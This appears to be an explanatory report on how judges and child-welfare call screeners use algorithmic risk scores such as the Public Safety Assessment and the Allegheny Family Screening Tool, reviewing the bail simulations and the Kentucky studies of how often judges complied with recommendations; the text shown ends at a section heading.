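# How judges and child-welfare call screeners respond to algorithmic risk scores

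## The decisions, the scores and what counts as an override

A risk score is a number that software computes from administrative records to rank a person or family by the estimated chance of a later event. In the United States, courts have used these scores mainly at the first hearing after an arrest and at sentencing, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Child-protection agencies use them at the telephone hotline, where staff sort reports of abuse and neglect. Agencies across the country take more than 4.1 million such calls a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020).

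In both settings a person still decides, so a score's effect depends on how that person responds to it. Two tools recur in the research. Judges see scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail hearings, and child-welfare hotline staff see scores from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

### The first hearing after an arrest

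At a first appearance, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or is released, and on what conditions. The person has not been convicted, and Imai and colleagues describe a consensus that courts should avoid jail at this stage unless release carries a high enough risk. Judges ordinarily weigh the risk that the person will miss later court dates and the risk of a new crime before the case ends, but state laws differ. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both risks along with other factors, while under the New York statute that Imai and colleagues cite, judges consider only the risk of missing court. A score for new crime therefore has a clearer legal role in Phoenix than under that statute.

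The hearing is usually short, and the file contains little information. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where a randomized trial of the PSA took place, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, usually from an earlier interview by a paralegal. The prosecutor sometimes added details of the arrest or the person's criminal history. The PSA doesn't use information about the person's ties to the area, so a judge who departs from the score may know something it leaves out.

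The mildest option is a signature bond, a written promise to return that costs nothing. A cash bond requires a deposit before release, and the judge can attach conditions such as monitoring to either. Sometimes the law removes an option without changing a defendant's score. On April 30, 2026, the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Kowalczyk* that courts cannot use unaffordable bail to keep people accused of misdemeanors or of nonviolent, non-sex felonies in jail before trial, according to a public defender's press release quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Mano Raju Hails California Supreme Court’s Landmark Kowalczyk Bail Decision* (2026). Judges can still order supervised release or detention, a San Francisco defence lawyer said in CBS News' *California Supreme Court ruling on bail sparks debate*.

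### A call to the hotline

Allegheny County has 1.2 million residents. Its hotline receives about 15,000 referrals (reports of suspected maltreatment) a year, and staff screen in about half, meaning they open an investigation. Alex Jutca, who leads analytics at the county's Department of Human Services, gives these figures in the Statecraft interview *How to Fix Risk Assessment in Child Welfare*.

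Call screeners in Allegheny County have discretion over only some referrals, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under Pennsylvania's "child protective service" statute, and the county must begin investigating them within 24 hours. All other referrals, including those about truancy, parents' substance use and much neglect, fall under "general protective services". For these, the call screener and a supervisor decide together whether to close the referral (screen it out), open an investigation, or order a field screen, which is a check on the child's safety before the final choice. A score could change whether anyone investigates only in this second category, which made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to the department's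 *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

The screener takes the caller's account, often calls back for more information, and looks up the family in a county system that joins child-welfare, jail, mental-health, drug-treatment and other records. The screener then rates risk and safety before running the AFST and consulting the supervisor. Staff could see much of the underlying data before the tool existed, but they had little time to read it, and the county could not ensure that different screeners gave the same fact the same weight. One screener might count a father's recent arrest while another never noticed it. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) add in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that screeners had historically relied heavily on the allegation itself.

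The county also changed its field-screen rule when it introduced the tool. Until then, staff had to do a field screen before closing a discretionary referral involving a child of six or younger. The new rule lowered the age to three and added other triggers, such as a fourth referral within two years with no earlier investigation. A comparison of screening before and after August 2016, when the AFST went live, therefore reflects both the rule change and the score.

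### How the PSA turns a record into a recommendation

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, built the PSA from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, according to its *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The PSA uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, a missed court date in the past two years, an older missed court date, and a past sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender.

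Each factor carries points, with separate weights for each outcome. The raw totals run from 0 to 7 for failure to appear, 0 to 13 for new criminal activity and 0 to 7 for new violent criminal activity (Stanford Law School, 2019). Software converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk, and the third into a flag that is either present or absent. The current rules, *PSA Requirements* (2022), come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool. They forbid scoring by hand or merging the three results into one, and require the report to list the person's result on every factor, so a judge can see nearly everything that went into the scores and the flag.

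A separate document maps combinations of scores, sometimes with other considerations, to a recommended action for the judge. Dane County called it the Decision Making Framework, and APPR now calls it a Release Conditions Matrix. In examples from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment*, a leaflet on Fresno County's website, the recommendation is release on recognizance (a promise to return) for a person who scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new crime, and release with pretrial services for a person who scores 5 and 6. Local officials write the matrix, so the same pair of scores can lead to different recommendations in neighbouring counties. A judge may accept the scores as good estimates of risk and still think the matrix too harsh or too lax.

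### How the AFST turns a family's records into a number

The first version of the AFST ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and contained two statistical models. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years of the referral. The re-referral model estimated the chance that a child would be referred again within two years if staff screened out the current referral. The developers tested more than 800 variables and kept 112.

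The tool then sorted each model's estimates into 20 equal bands. A child in band 20 is in the top 5% of estimated risk, so the number is a rank and does not mean a 20% chance of anything, or a 100% chance. For a referral with several children, the screener saw only the largest band across both models and all the children:

shown score = the maximum, over every child *i*, of *P*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ

*P* is the placement band and *R* is the re-referral band. In the developers' example, an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15, the highest of the four scores.

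The label "mandatory screen-in" appeared when at least one child had a placement score of 18 or more, whatever the re-referral scores were (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). A family whose highest scores were 20 for re-referral and 17 for placement would show a 20 without the label, while a family whose highest score of either kind was an 18 for placement would show an 18 with it. Despite the label, a supervisor could approve closing the referral without an investigation, and the county documented and reviewed those decisions.

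The second version, from December 2018, changed what the number means. It dropped the re-referral model and predicts only court-ordered removal from home. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons. High re-referral scores could reflect custody disputes that generate repeated calls. Calls are also the point in the process where Black children are most over-represented, and screeners found that many high-scoring referrals did not look like cases for investigation. The new version added the allegations and birth records as inputs and removed public-benefit records. It also came with new rules:

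| Referral | What staff see | Default | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score above 17, with a child aged 16 or younger | "High-Risk Protocol" | Screen in; a supervisor can override in writing | 24% |
| Highest score below 11, all children 12 or older | "Low-Risk Protocol" | Screen out; staff can override | 4% |
| All others | The score, on a bar from green to red | None | 72% |

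Scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15% of children by construction, yet 24% of referrals meet the high-risk rule. One likely reason is that each referral is assigned the highest score among its children, so every additional child adds another chance of a high score.

### Adherence, override and influence

Adherence means deciding in line with the recommendation, whether or not the score caused the decision. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, in either direction. For example, a judge who sets cash bail when the matrix recommends release on a promise overrides it towards severity, while a supervisor who approves closing a flagged referral overrides the AFST towards leniency. An override is corrective if the computer had miscalculated the displayed score. A software fault in Allegheny County later allowed researchers to look for corrective overrides.

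A decision can only be an override if there is a recommendation to depart from. The second AFST gives a score but no recommendation for 72% of referrals, so anyone counting overrides among them has to choose a cut-off that the county never set. Overriding also takes more effort in some systems than in others. The Dane County judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Under the first AFST, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral, but no equivalent rule applied to investigating a family with a score of 2.

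Departures from the score are also part of the design. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a hotline screener can trust the estimate of long-term risk and still not follow it, because that risk is one consideration among several and may not be relevant to the call. Jutca gives the example of a teenager at high risk of ending up on juvenile probation but with no sign of danger at home, whom staff would rightly screen out. He would expect them to screen in a family with little history if the caller described something grave.

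High adherence is weak evidence that a score influenced decisions. Before the AFST went live, its developers ran the model on past referrals and found that staff had already screened in 75% of those it would have flagged. Suppose that after adoption staff screened in 80% of flagged referrals. Adherence would be 80%, but the screen-in rate would have risen by only five percentage points, and something else, such as a new field-screen rule, could have caused that rise. In Dane County, the judge's decisions were harsher for people with higher PSA scores even in cases where the judge never saw the scores. Because judges and screeners consider many of the same facts that the models use, measuring a score's influence requires a comparison with similar cases decided without it.

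### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following a system's output despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. A screener makes an error of omission by dismissing a worrying call because no flag appeared, and an error of commission by opening an investigation because of a mistaken high score, despite contrary evidence from the call. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a system's output even where following it would help, especially after seeing it err.

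Earlier research gives mixed evidence on whether judges and screeners are likely to rely too much on the scores or resist them. Studies of automation bias have mostly looked at diagnosis, as in cockpits and hospitals, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly looked at forecasts of human behaviour, where every method makes mistakes. Bail decisions involve forecasts, while hotline calls also require a judgment about what has already happened to a child. Complexity and time pressure, both common on a busy hotline, push people towards over-reliance. Accountability to the public seems to reduce it, which might matter for elected judges.

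An override rate alone cannot show whether people rely on a score too much or too little. A researcher can identify automation bias only by knowing that the score was wrong and that the person had the means to notice. Identifying algorithm aversion requires evidence that following the score would have led to a better decision, and that evidence is often missing.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

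A court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing or commit a new crime only if the defendant is released. This is called the selective labels problem. Lenders have it too, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Court records therefore eventually show what happened after a judge released someone against the recommendation, but they cannot show that a detention was needless when a judge detained someone the matrix recommended releasing.

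Hotlines have a different version of the problem. Coston and colleagues note that agencies can observe later outcomes both for children whose families were investigated and for those whose families were not. Write *X* for the family's records, *Y* for the outcome that followed and *Y*⁰ for the outcome that would have followed without an investigation. A model fitted to all past cases estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome under the decisions staff made. A screener deciding whether to investigate needs E[*Y*⁰ | *X*]. These differ most for families whom past investigations helped, because their good outcomes make similar families look safe to leave alone.

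The AFST also has this problem. Its developers built the second version using only the 45,801 records, out of 82,211, of children whose referrals staff had screened in. They trained the model on 32,224 of these and used the other 13,577 to test it. The score therefore estimates a child's chance of removal if there is an investigation, which differs from the danger to the child if nobody visits. Removal is also a decision by the child-protection system and a court. In the county's older data, 13% of screened-in children entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those screened out. Good screening would produce that gap, but so would the fact that removal usually follows an investigation.

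### Which tools are in use in 2026

Both main tools are still in use. APPR offers the PSA to courts and tells them to pair it with a local matrix (*How the PSA Works*). Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the AFST as a current aid to screeners and supervisors on its official page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. It describes the tool's target as a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is looser than court-ordered removal, the outcome the second version was built to predict.

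Oregon stopped using its child-welfare hotline tool within weeks of an Associated Press investigation into racial patterns in Allegheny's tool, according to Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026). The source is an advocacy newsletter hostile to such systems.

Illinois stopped using a different product in December 2017, after it rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury. Los Angeles County dropped one pilot because of false alarms and, by the same account, later adopted a separate model permanently. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports that New York City has scored families since 2018 and that its agency says the scores only set the order in which staff review cases.

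Federal funding may lead more child-welfare agencies to use predictive tools. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an earlier instalment of the newsletter's series, describes a $6 million federal programme for agencies to pilot predictive analytics, including in hotline intake. The first awards are expected around September 30, 2026.

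## What designers and simulations predicted before adoption

Supporters of risk scores expected them to help because bail decisions depend on predictions, and people are bad at predicting. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the task as hard even for experienced judges, since people struggle to reason about probabilities. If judges often misjudge who will miss court, a better ranking of defendants could reduce missed appearances without jailing more people, or reduce jailing without increasing missed appearances.

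### The New York bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known estimate of these gains. It estimates what would have happened in New York City if an algorithm had decided whom to release. The data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and judges had released nearly three quarters of them.

The researchers trained a model on part of the data to predict which released defendants would miss a court date. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees of yes-or-no questions built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model used only information that judges had at the hearing, such as the charge and criminal record, and did not use race. The researchers then ranked defendants in a separate part of the data by their predicted chance of missing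 court. Judges had released about half of the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

That apparent mistake doesn't prove that the algorithm would have chosen better. Judges see things that the data leave out, such as a relative in the courtroom or a defendant's manner. The people they jailed may have been more dangerous than their records suggested, and nobody can check because the data don't show what those people would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

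Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working in that courtroom that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar mixes of defendants. The comparison went as follows:

1. Sort the judges into five groups by the share of defendants they release.
2. Take the defendants released by the most lenient group. The data show whether each of them later missed court.
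3. Have the algorithm jail the riskiest of these defendants, one after another, until the share still free equals the share that a stricter group releases.
4. Count the missed court dates among those still free, and compare the total with the stricter group's.

Suppose the lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and a stricter group releases 76. The algorithm removes the seven it ranks as riskiest from the lenient judges' 83. The remaining 76 were all released, so the researchers know how they behaved. By this test, the algorithm could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing roughly half as many additional people.

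The method can test a decision to jail someone whom a lenient judge released, but not a decision to release someone whom even the lenient judges jailed. The algorithm also starts from a list of defendants whom those judges have already screened based on what they noticed at the hearing. The result is therefore good evidence that strict judges pick the wrong additional people to jail, but weaker evidence about an algorithm that decides every case without a judge screening them first.

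The paper's main figures come from a second simulation, which decides every case from scratch. The algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and releases the safest first. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. At the judges' own jailing rate, the rule cut "crime" by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A city could not have both reductions in full, because they come from the same improvement. When the researchers assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records implied, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

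The paper uses "crime" in those figures as shorthand for a missed court date, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. It also reports reductions in rearrest, including for violent crime, and smaller racial disparities in jailing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) repeats the shorthand, summarising the result as a possible 24% cut in crime without a larger jail population. A reader could easily take "crime" there to mean robberies and assaults.

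Stevenson and Doleac's more serious objection is that the simulation may overstate how often judges err. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, and young defendants tend to get high risk scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk and still think jail is wrong for someone that age. In a simulation that counts only missed court dates or arrests, this choice looks the same as a bad prediction.

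In later work that supports a narrower claim about judges' errors, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't establish that most judges would do better by deferring to a model. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the original simulation study, have since gone beyond old records. Their 2021 paper discusses an algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab built for New York City with support from the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency.

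### What Kentucky and Virginia expected

Kentucky and Virginia adopted their tools years before the New York simulation appeared, and their lawmakers wanted to incarcerate fewer people. Kentucky had had pretrial tools for decades, but courts used them inconsistently. A 2011 law, House Bill 463, made a risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy, the state's public defender agency, predicted in its newsletter that pretrial release would become more common and more consistent. It expected most low- and moderate-risk defendants to be released without paying bail, though those at moderate risk might have to meet other conditions.

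According to the news site Corrections1, supporters hoped the law would save the state $400 million over ten years, mainly by sending fewer people to prison on drug charges, and the law also aimed to cut county spending on pretrial jail. Spalding (2016) reported that the savings fell far short. Bail scores were only one part of the law, so its overall savings are a poor test of the scores.

A better measure of the expected effect on bail is the release rate if judges had always followed the new default, which was immediate release without a secured financial bond for anyone at low or moderate risk. Before the law, 63% of these defendants were released before trial. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, calculate that full compliance would have raised that rate by 37 percentage points, to 100%. It actually rose by four points, and the increase did not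 last.

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. Legislators knew this would fill the prisons, so they also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and decided to use risk assessment to pick them. Diversion could mean probation instead of jail, or a short jail term instead of prison.

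The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built the score from a sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to predict a new felony conviction within three years of a person's return to the community. It then set the cutoff so that the lowest-scoring 25% fell below it. It based the cutoff on the number of prison beds the state wanted to free, rather than on an acceptable chance of a new felony.

The target is also a poor guide to how many decisions would change. In a 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would increase diversion among eligible offenders by at most 25%. But Virginia judges were already diverting 34% of eligible offenders before the tool went statewide in 2002, and the rate hardly changed afterward. The more the offenders already being diverted overlapped with those the score identified, the fewer decisions full compliance would have changed.

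Virginia wanted longer sentences for people convicted of sex offences who had high risk scores, so it used a separate tool to raise the top of their recommended sentencing range. The state was thus counting on risk scores to make judges harsher with this group and more lenient with another.

### What Allegheny County expected

In its 2014 request for proposals, Allegheny County asked for more consistent use of county records, fairer direction of public resources to the most vulnerable residents, and better health and safety. It did not aim to reduce investigations by a stated amount. In its design report, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services then had to define a good screening decision. This is harder than defining a good bail decision because an investigation can help a family but can also frighten and stigmatise it.

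The designers settled on two signs of good screening. Few children whose referrals staff screened out should be referred to the hotline again or later enter foster care. A high share of those screened in should turn out to need foster care, which would suggest that investigators were visiting the right homes. According to the report, the county should also investigate as few families as possible, all else being equal.

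By these standards, past screening looked poor. More than half of the children whose referrals staff had screened out were referred again within two years. Staff had also screened out a quarter of the referrals that the model would have flagged, and screened in 24% of those in the lowest-risk group. About 22% of the flagged group entered foster care within two years, compared with about 2% of the lowest-risk group.

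A rough estimate from the report's figures suggests that if screeners had strictly followed the score, the county would have carried out almost the same number of investigations, but some would have involved different families. Flagged referrals made up 24% of the total, and investigating all of them would have added investigations in about 6% of all referrals. The lowest-risk group made up 20%, and closing all of those would have removed investigations in about 5% of all referrals.

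The designers also checked whether the score reflected real harm or only the agency's own habits. They matched referred children to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Among children with a placement score of 20, 3.14% had visited the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1. Hospital visits don't depend on what a call screener decides, so this difference suggests that the score reflected more than the agency's habits. The model also did better than a simple rule. If staff had flagged every referral with at least two earlier ones in the past year, 15% of the flagged cases would have led to foster care. Flagging the same number by model score would have raised that to 27%.

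The flag would have caught 60 of 123 cases (49%) in which a child died or nearly died, but this partly reflects the designers' choice of a threshold that would catch as many of these cases as possible. Many of the deaths and injuries also happened before the referral or at the same time. Only 18 cases had a score from a call more than 50 days before the event. The designers say that they used these cases to identify high-risk families, and do not claim that a flag would have prevented the harm.

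### The assumption about human behaviour

All of these estimates compare an imaginary system in which every decision follows the rule with one in which people keep deciding as they did in the old data. Albright, in slides for a study of Kentucky bail decisions, draws the same contrast between research in which humans get no algorithmic information and research in which the algorithm's rule dictates the outcome. Real courts and hotlines fall between the two, because a person sees the score and then decides. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) make the same criticism of most of the economics research that had supported risk assessment.

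Allegheny County's designers wrote that they never meant the tool to replace staff, and trainers told screeners that they could still screen out referrals with high scores and screen in those with low ones. That policy was sensible, but it means that results from old referrals can show only how well the model sorts families, not how often a screener would change a decision after seeing the score.

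People may also change what they do in ways that no rule covers. A judge might follow a recommendation to release someone but add stricter conditions. A screener who trusts the flag to catch dangerous cases might spend less time reading a family's records. In Virginia, the score was available during plea bargaining, so prosecutors could respond to it before a judge saw the case. These changes won't necessarily make results worse than the simulation predicted, because staff could do better by using information the model lacks.

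The predicted effect of a risk tool depends on how often judges are assumed to follow its recommendations. Suppose a court sees 1,000 defendants, of whom 700 are at low or moderate risk, and judges already release 350 of the 700. A new policy recommends releasing all 700. It would add 350 releases if judges always complied, but only 140 if they complied in 40% of the cases where the recommendation would change their decision.

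Judges would then release 490 of the 700, so their adherence would be 70%. That figure overstates the score's effect, because half of the group would have been released without it.

The rearrest rate depends on which 140 people the judges choose. Suppose 14% of the 350 people already released (49 people) are rearrested, and that of the 350 whom judges would have jailed, half have a 10% chance of rearrest if released and half have a 30% chance. This count excludes the 300 high-risk defendants because the policy doesn't affect them.

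| What judges do | Extra releases | Rearrests among those released | Rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide as before | 0 | 49 of 350 | 14.0% |
| Release all 700 | 350 | 119 of 700 | 17.0% |
| Follow the policy for 140 people with a 10% risk | 140 | 63 of 490 | 12.9% |
| Follow it for 70 people from each half | 140 | 77 of 490 | 15.7% |
| Follow it for 140 people with a 30% risk | 140 | 91 of 490 | 18.6% |

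The last three rows have the same number of releases and the same adherence, yet the rearrest rate ranges from below the old level to above what full compliance would have produced. In the last row, judges pick the riskier half, which could easily happen if that half were mostly young and judges welcomed a reason to keep young people out of jail.

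## Bail decisions in Kentucky and Texas after risk scores arrived

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. It made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions and set a default of no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied bail, release and pretrial misconduct after the law took effect. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, later studied the recommendation against money bail separately from the score. Their results show that judges did not fully comply, and suggest that the recommendation mattered more than the information behind it.

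### How a Kentucky judge set bail

Kentucky has used some form of pretrial risk assessment since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the process around the time of the law. After an arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge heard about the defendant and the alleged incident and decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges.

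The officer calculated a score from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added seven points, more than any other factor, while a past felony conviction added one. The judge heard only the risk level: low for 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13, and high for 14 or more.

Money bail in Kentucky could require a defendant to pay the full amount in cash, pay 10% of it, or pledge property in which the defendant held equity worth twice the bail, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. The state banned commercial bail bonds in 1976, so a defendant who could not pay had no bondsman to turn to.

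The new law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. For everyone else, a judge had to give a reason for overriding the default, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

The legislature asked for a large change. In Albright's data, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases. The recommendation covered every score below 14, whereas a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice. The choice of 14 reflected how many people the state wanted judges to release without payment and was not required by the scores themselves.

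### What changed, and how long it lasted

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson used records of more than one million criminal cases. She used an interrupted time series, which compares outcomes after a policy starts with their level and trend before it. A sudden break at the start date is evidence that the policy had an effect.

The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after risk scores arrived, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

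The effect on who stayed in jail was much smaller. The share of defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas Stevenson and Doleac calculated in their brief for the American Constitution Society that full compliance would have produced a 37-point rise. The figures are not quite comparable, because the four-point rise in Stevenson's article covers all defendants, including those at high risk. But if 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, as in Albright's data, releasing all of them would have raised the overall rate by at least 27 points, even if every high-risk defendant had stayed in jail.

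Bail decisions changed more than release rates because many defendants can pay bail. Someone who would have posted $500 to go home now went home without paying. If the law changed nothing else, the two figures imply that about nine of every 13 people newly spared money bail would have been released anyway. This calculation is rough, but it shows why counting bail decisions can overstate the effect on the jail population. The law still saved those people money, which could matter a lot to a poor defendant.

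Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased in Kentucky, although the New York simulation had suggested that better predictions could allow more releases without an increase in either. Both could have increased even if the scores ranked people accurately. More people were free to miss court or commit a crime, and some who would have been released anyway no longer stood to lose money if they missed court. Judges also chose which recommendations to follow, so the people they released were not necessarily those the scores ranked as safest.

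By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial rise in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also saw judges overriding the tool's findings.

Kentucky replaced its own assessment with the PSA in July 2013, so the 2016 figure compares decisions made with different tools. Habit is a plausible explanation for the decline, but some of it could reflect how the PSA classified defendants, or a change in who was being arrested, rather than judges losing interest in the recommendation.

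### Why the timing isn't enough

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. House Bill 463, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations for many misdemeanors instead of making arrests. If the mildest cases stopped reaching judges, the remaining cases would be more serious on average, and the release rate could fall even if judges treated each kind of case as before. That would hide part of the law's effect on judges. Other changes could exaggerate the effect. The legislature passed the bill because incarceration had grown, and judges may have felt pressure to release more people regardless of their risk scores.

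The longer a change in bail decisions takes, the harder it is to attribute to a law. Slow changes in crime or policing can't easily explain a jump in the month the law starts, but they can much more easily explain a decline over four and a half years.

Even if the law caused the whole jump, the comparison can't show which part of the law was responsible. Judges had to consider the score, received a recommendation, and had to give a reason for departing from it. Someone designing a similar policy elsewhere would want to know whether showing judges the score is enough by itself.

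### The same score with a new recommendation

Albright's study relies on the fact that Kentucky judges already had access to the risk level before June 2011. The law added a recommendation for some defendants without changing how officers calculated the score. She used more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when the state last adjusted the scoring rules, to June 30, 2013, just before Kentucky adopted the PSA. She left out offences that police were now supposed to handle by citation.

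Her first comparison uses high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a control group. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change among high-risk defendants from the change among low- and moderate-risk ones. A general push for leniency that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

The recommendation increased release without money bail by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, a relative increase of about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The two groups' release rates had moved together in the months before the law.

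The second comparison covers only defendants near the cut-off. Those who scored 13 got the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, although their estimated risk was nearly the same. After the law, scoring 13 rather than 14 made release without money bail 13.7 percentage points more likely.

Only part of that gap came from the recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, and about 60% of those just above had a past felony conviction, compared with about 40% of those just below. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation. Defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail 16% of the time, so 7.6 points is also an increase of almost half.

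Before the law took effect, judges could hear the risk level but did not have to, and some officers may never have mentioned it. This weakens the argument, because the law would have given new information, along with the recommendation, to judges who had not heard the risk level.

To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6. The label changes there from low to moderate, but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in release without money bail at that point was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 after. If the label mattered equally whenever a judge heard it, judges had been hearing it in about 81% of cases before the law (6.7 ÷ 8.3). She then adjusted her estimate at the higher cut-off:

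| Gap between scores of 13 and 14, in percentage points | If judges always heard the level before the law | If they heard it in 81% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap after the law | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Due to the label and past felonies | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Due to the recommendation | 7.6 | 6.2 |

She also looked at people charged with a misdemeanor who had a score of 0. Their low risk would have been obvious from the call, so the judge should have learned almost nothing new from a label. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

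These checks make it hard to believe that new information explains the whole effect. The estimates near the cut-off are less certain than they look in the table, because Albright had under three months of data from before the law, and the 81% figure depends on those months too. The broader comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, which works only if nothing besides the recommendation affected the other defendants differently. A legislature trying to empty jails of low-risk people might well have influenced judges in other ways.

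The recommendation was also written into a state law. A similar suggestion from a software company or a county office might carry less weight.

### Did the recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, voters and newspapers may blame the judge. If the release followed a recommendation from the legislature, the judge can share that blame. Judges are rarely blamed for jailing someone who would have behaved well, because nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

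She puts this in a simple model. A judge sets money bail when its expected cost is lower than the expected cost of release without it:

*P*(jail) × *C*(jail) < *P*(misconduct) × *C*(misconduct)

*P*(jail) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge sets money bail, and *C*(jail) is the cost to the judge when that happens. *P*(misconduct) is the chance of a missed court date or a new crime after release without money bail, and *C*(misconduct) is the cost to the judge of that outcome.

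Suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 2, so the expected loss from bail is 1. If released, the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 6. The expected loss from release is 1.2, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation reduces the blame to a loss of 4, the expected loss from release falls to 0.8, and the judge releases the same defendant even though the judge's beliefs about risk haven't changed.

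Under the model, if recommendations affected decisions only by informing judges, adding a recommendation to a risk level that judges already knew would have no effect. Albright found a large effect, including for defendants who were plainly low risk, which is strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges.

The increase is much weaker evidence that blame was the reason. Judges might have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it law and they thought they should obey, or because they took it as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept. Or release may have become the easier choice, since setting money bail now required a reason. Any of these would produce the same increase, and the court records don't measure how much blame judges expected.

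Some indirect evidence supports the blame explanation. Albright cites reporting that judges in New York told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures.

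Kentucky elects its judges. If they respond to the recommendation because it protects them from voters' blame, those who face real competition should respond more. Albright had election data for 94 judges. Those who had faced an opponent in 2010 did not respond noticeably more than those who had not, and her estimates suggest they responded slightly less. This result does not support the blame explanation, but the test is weak, because 94 judges is a small sample and one past election is a poor measure of how much a judge worries about the next one.

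Judges' later return to money bail is also hard to explain if the recommendation gave them lasting protection from blame. Perhaps some learned that the public blamed them anyway. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show what happened in the following years.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

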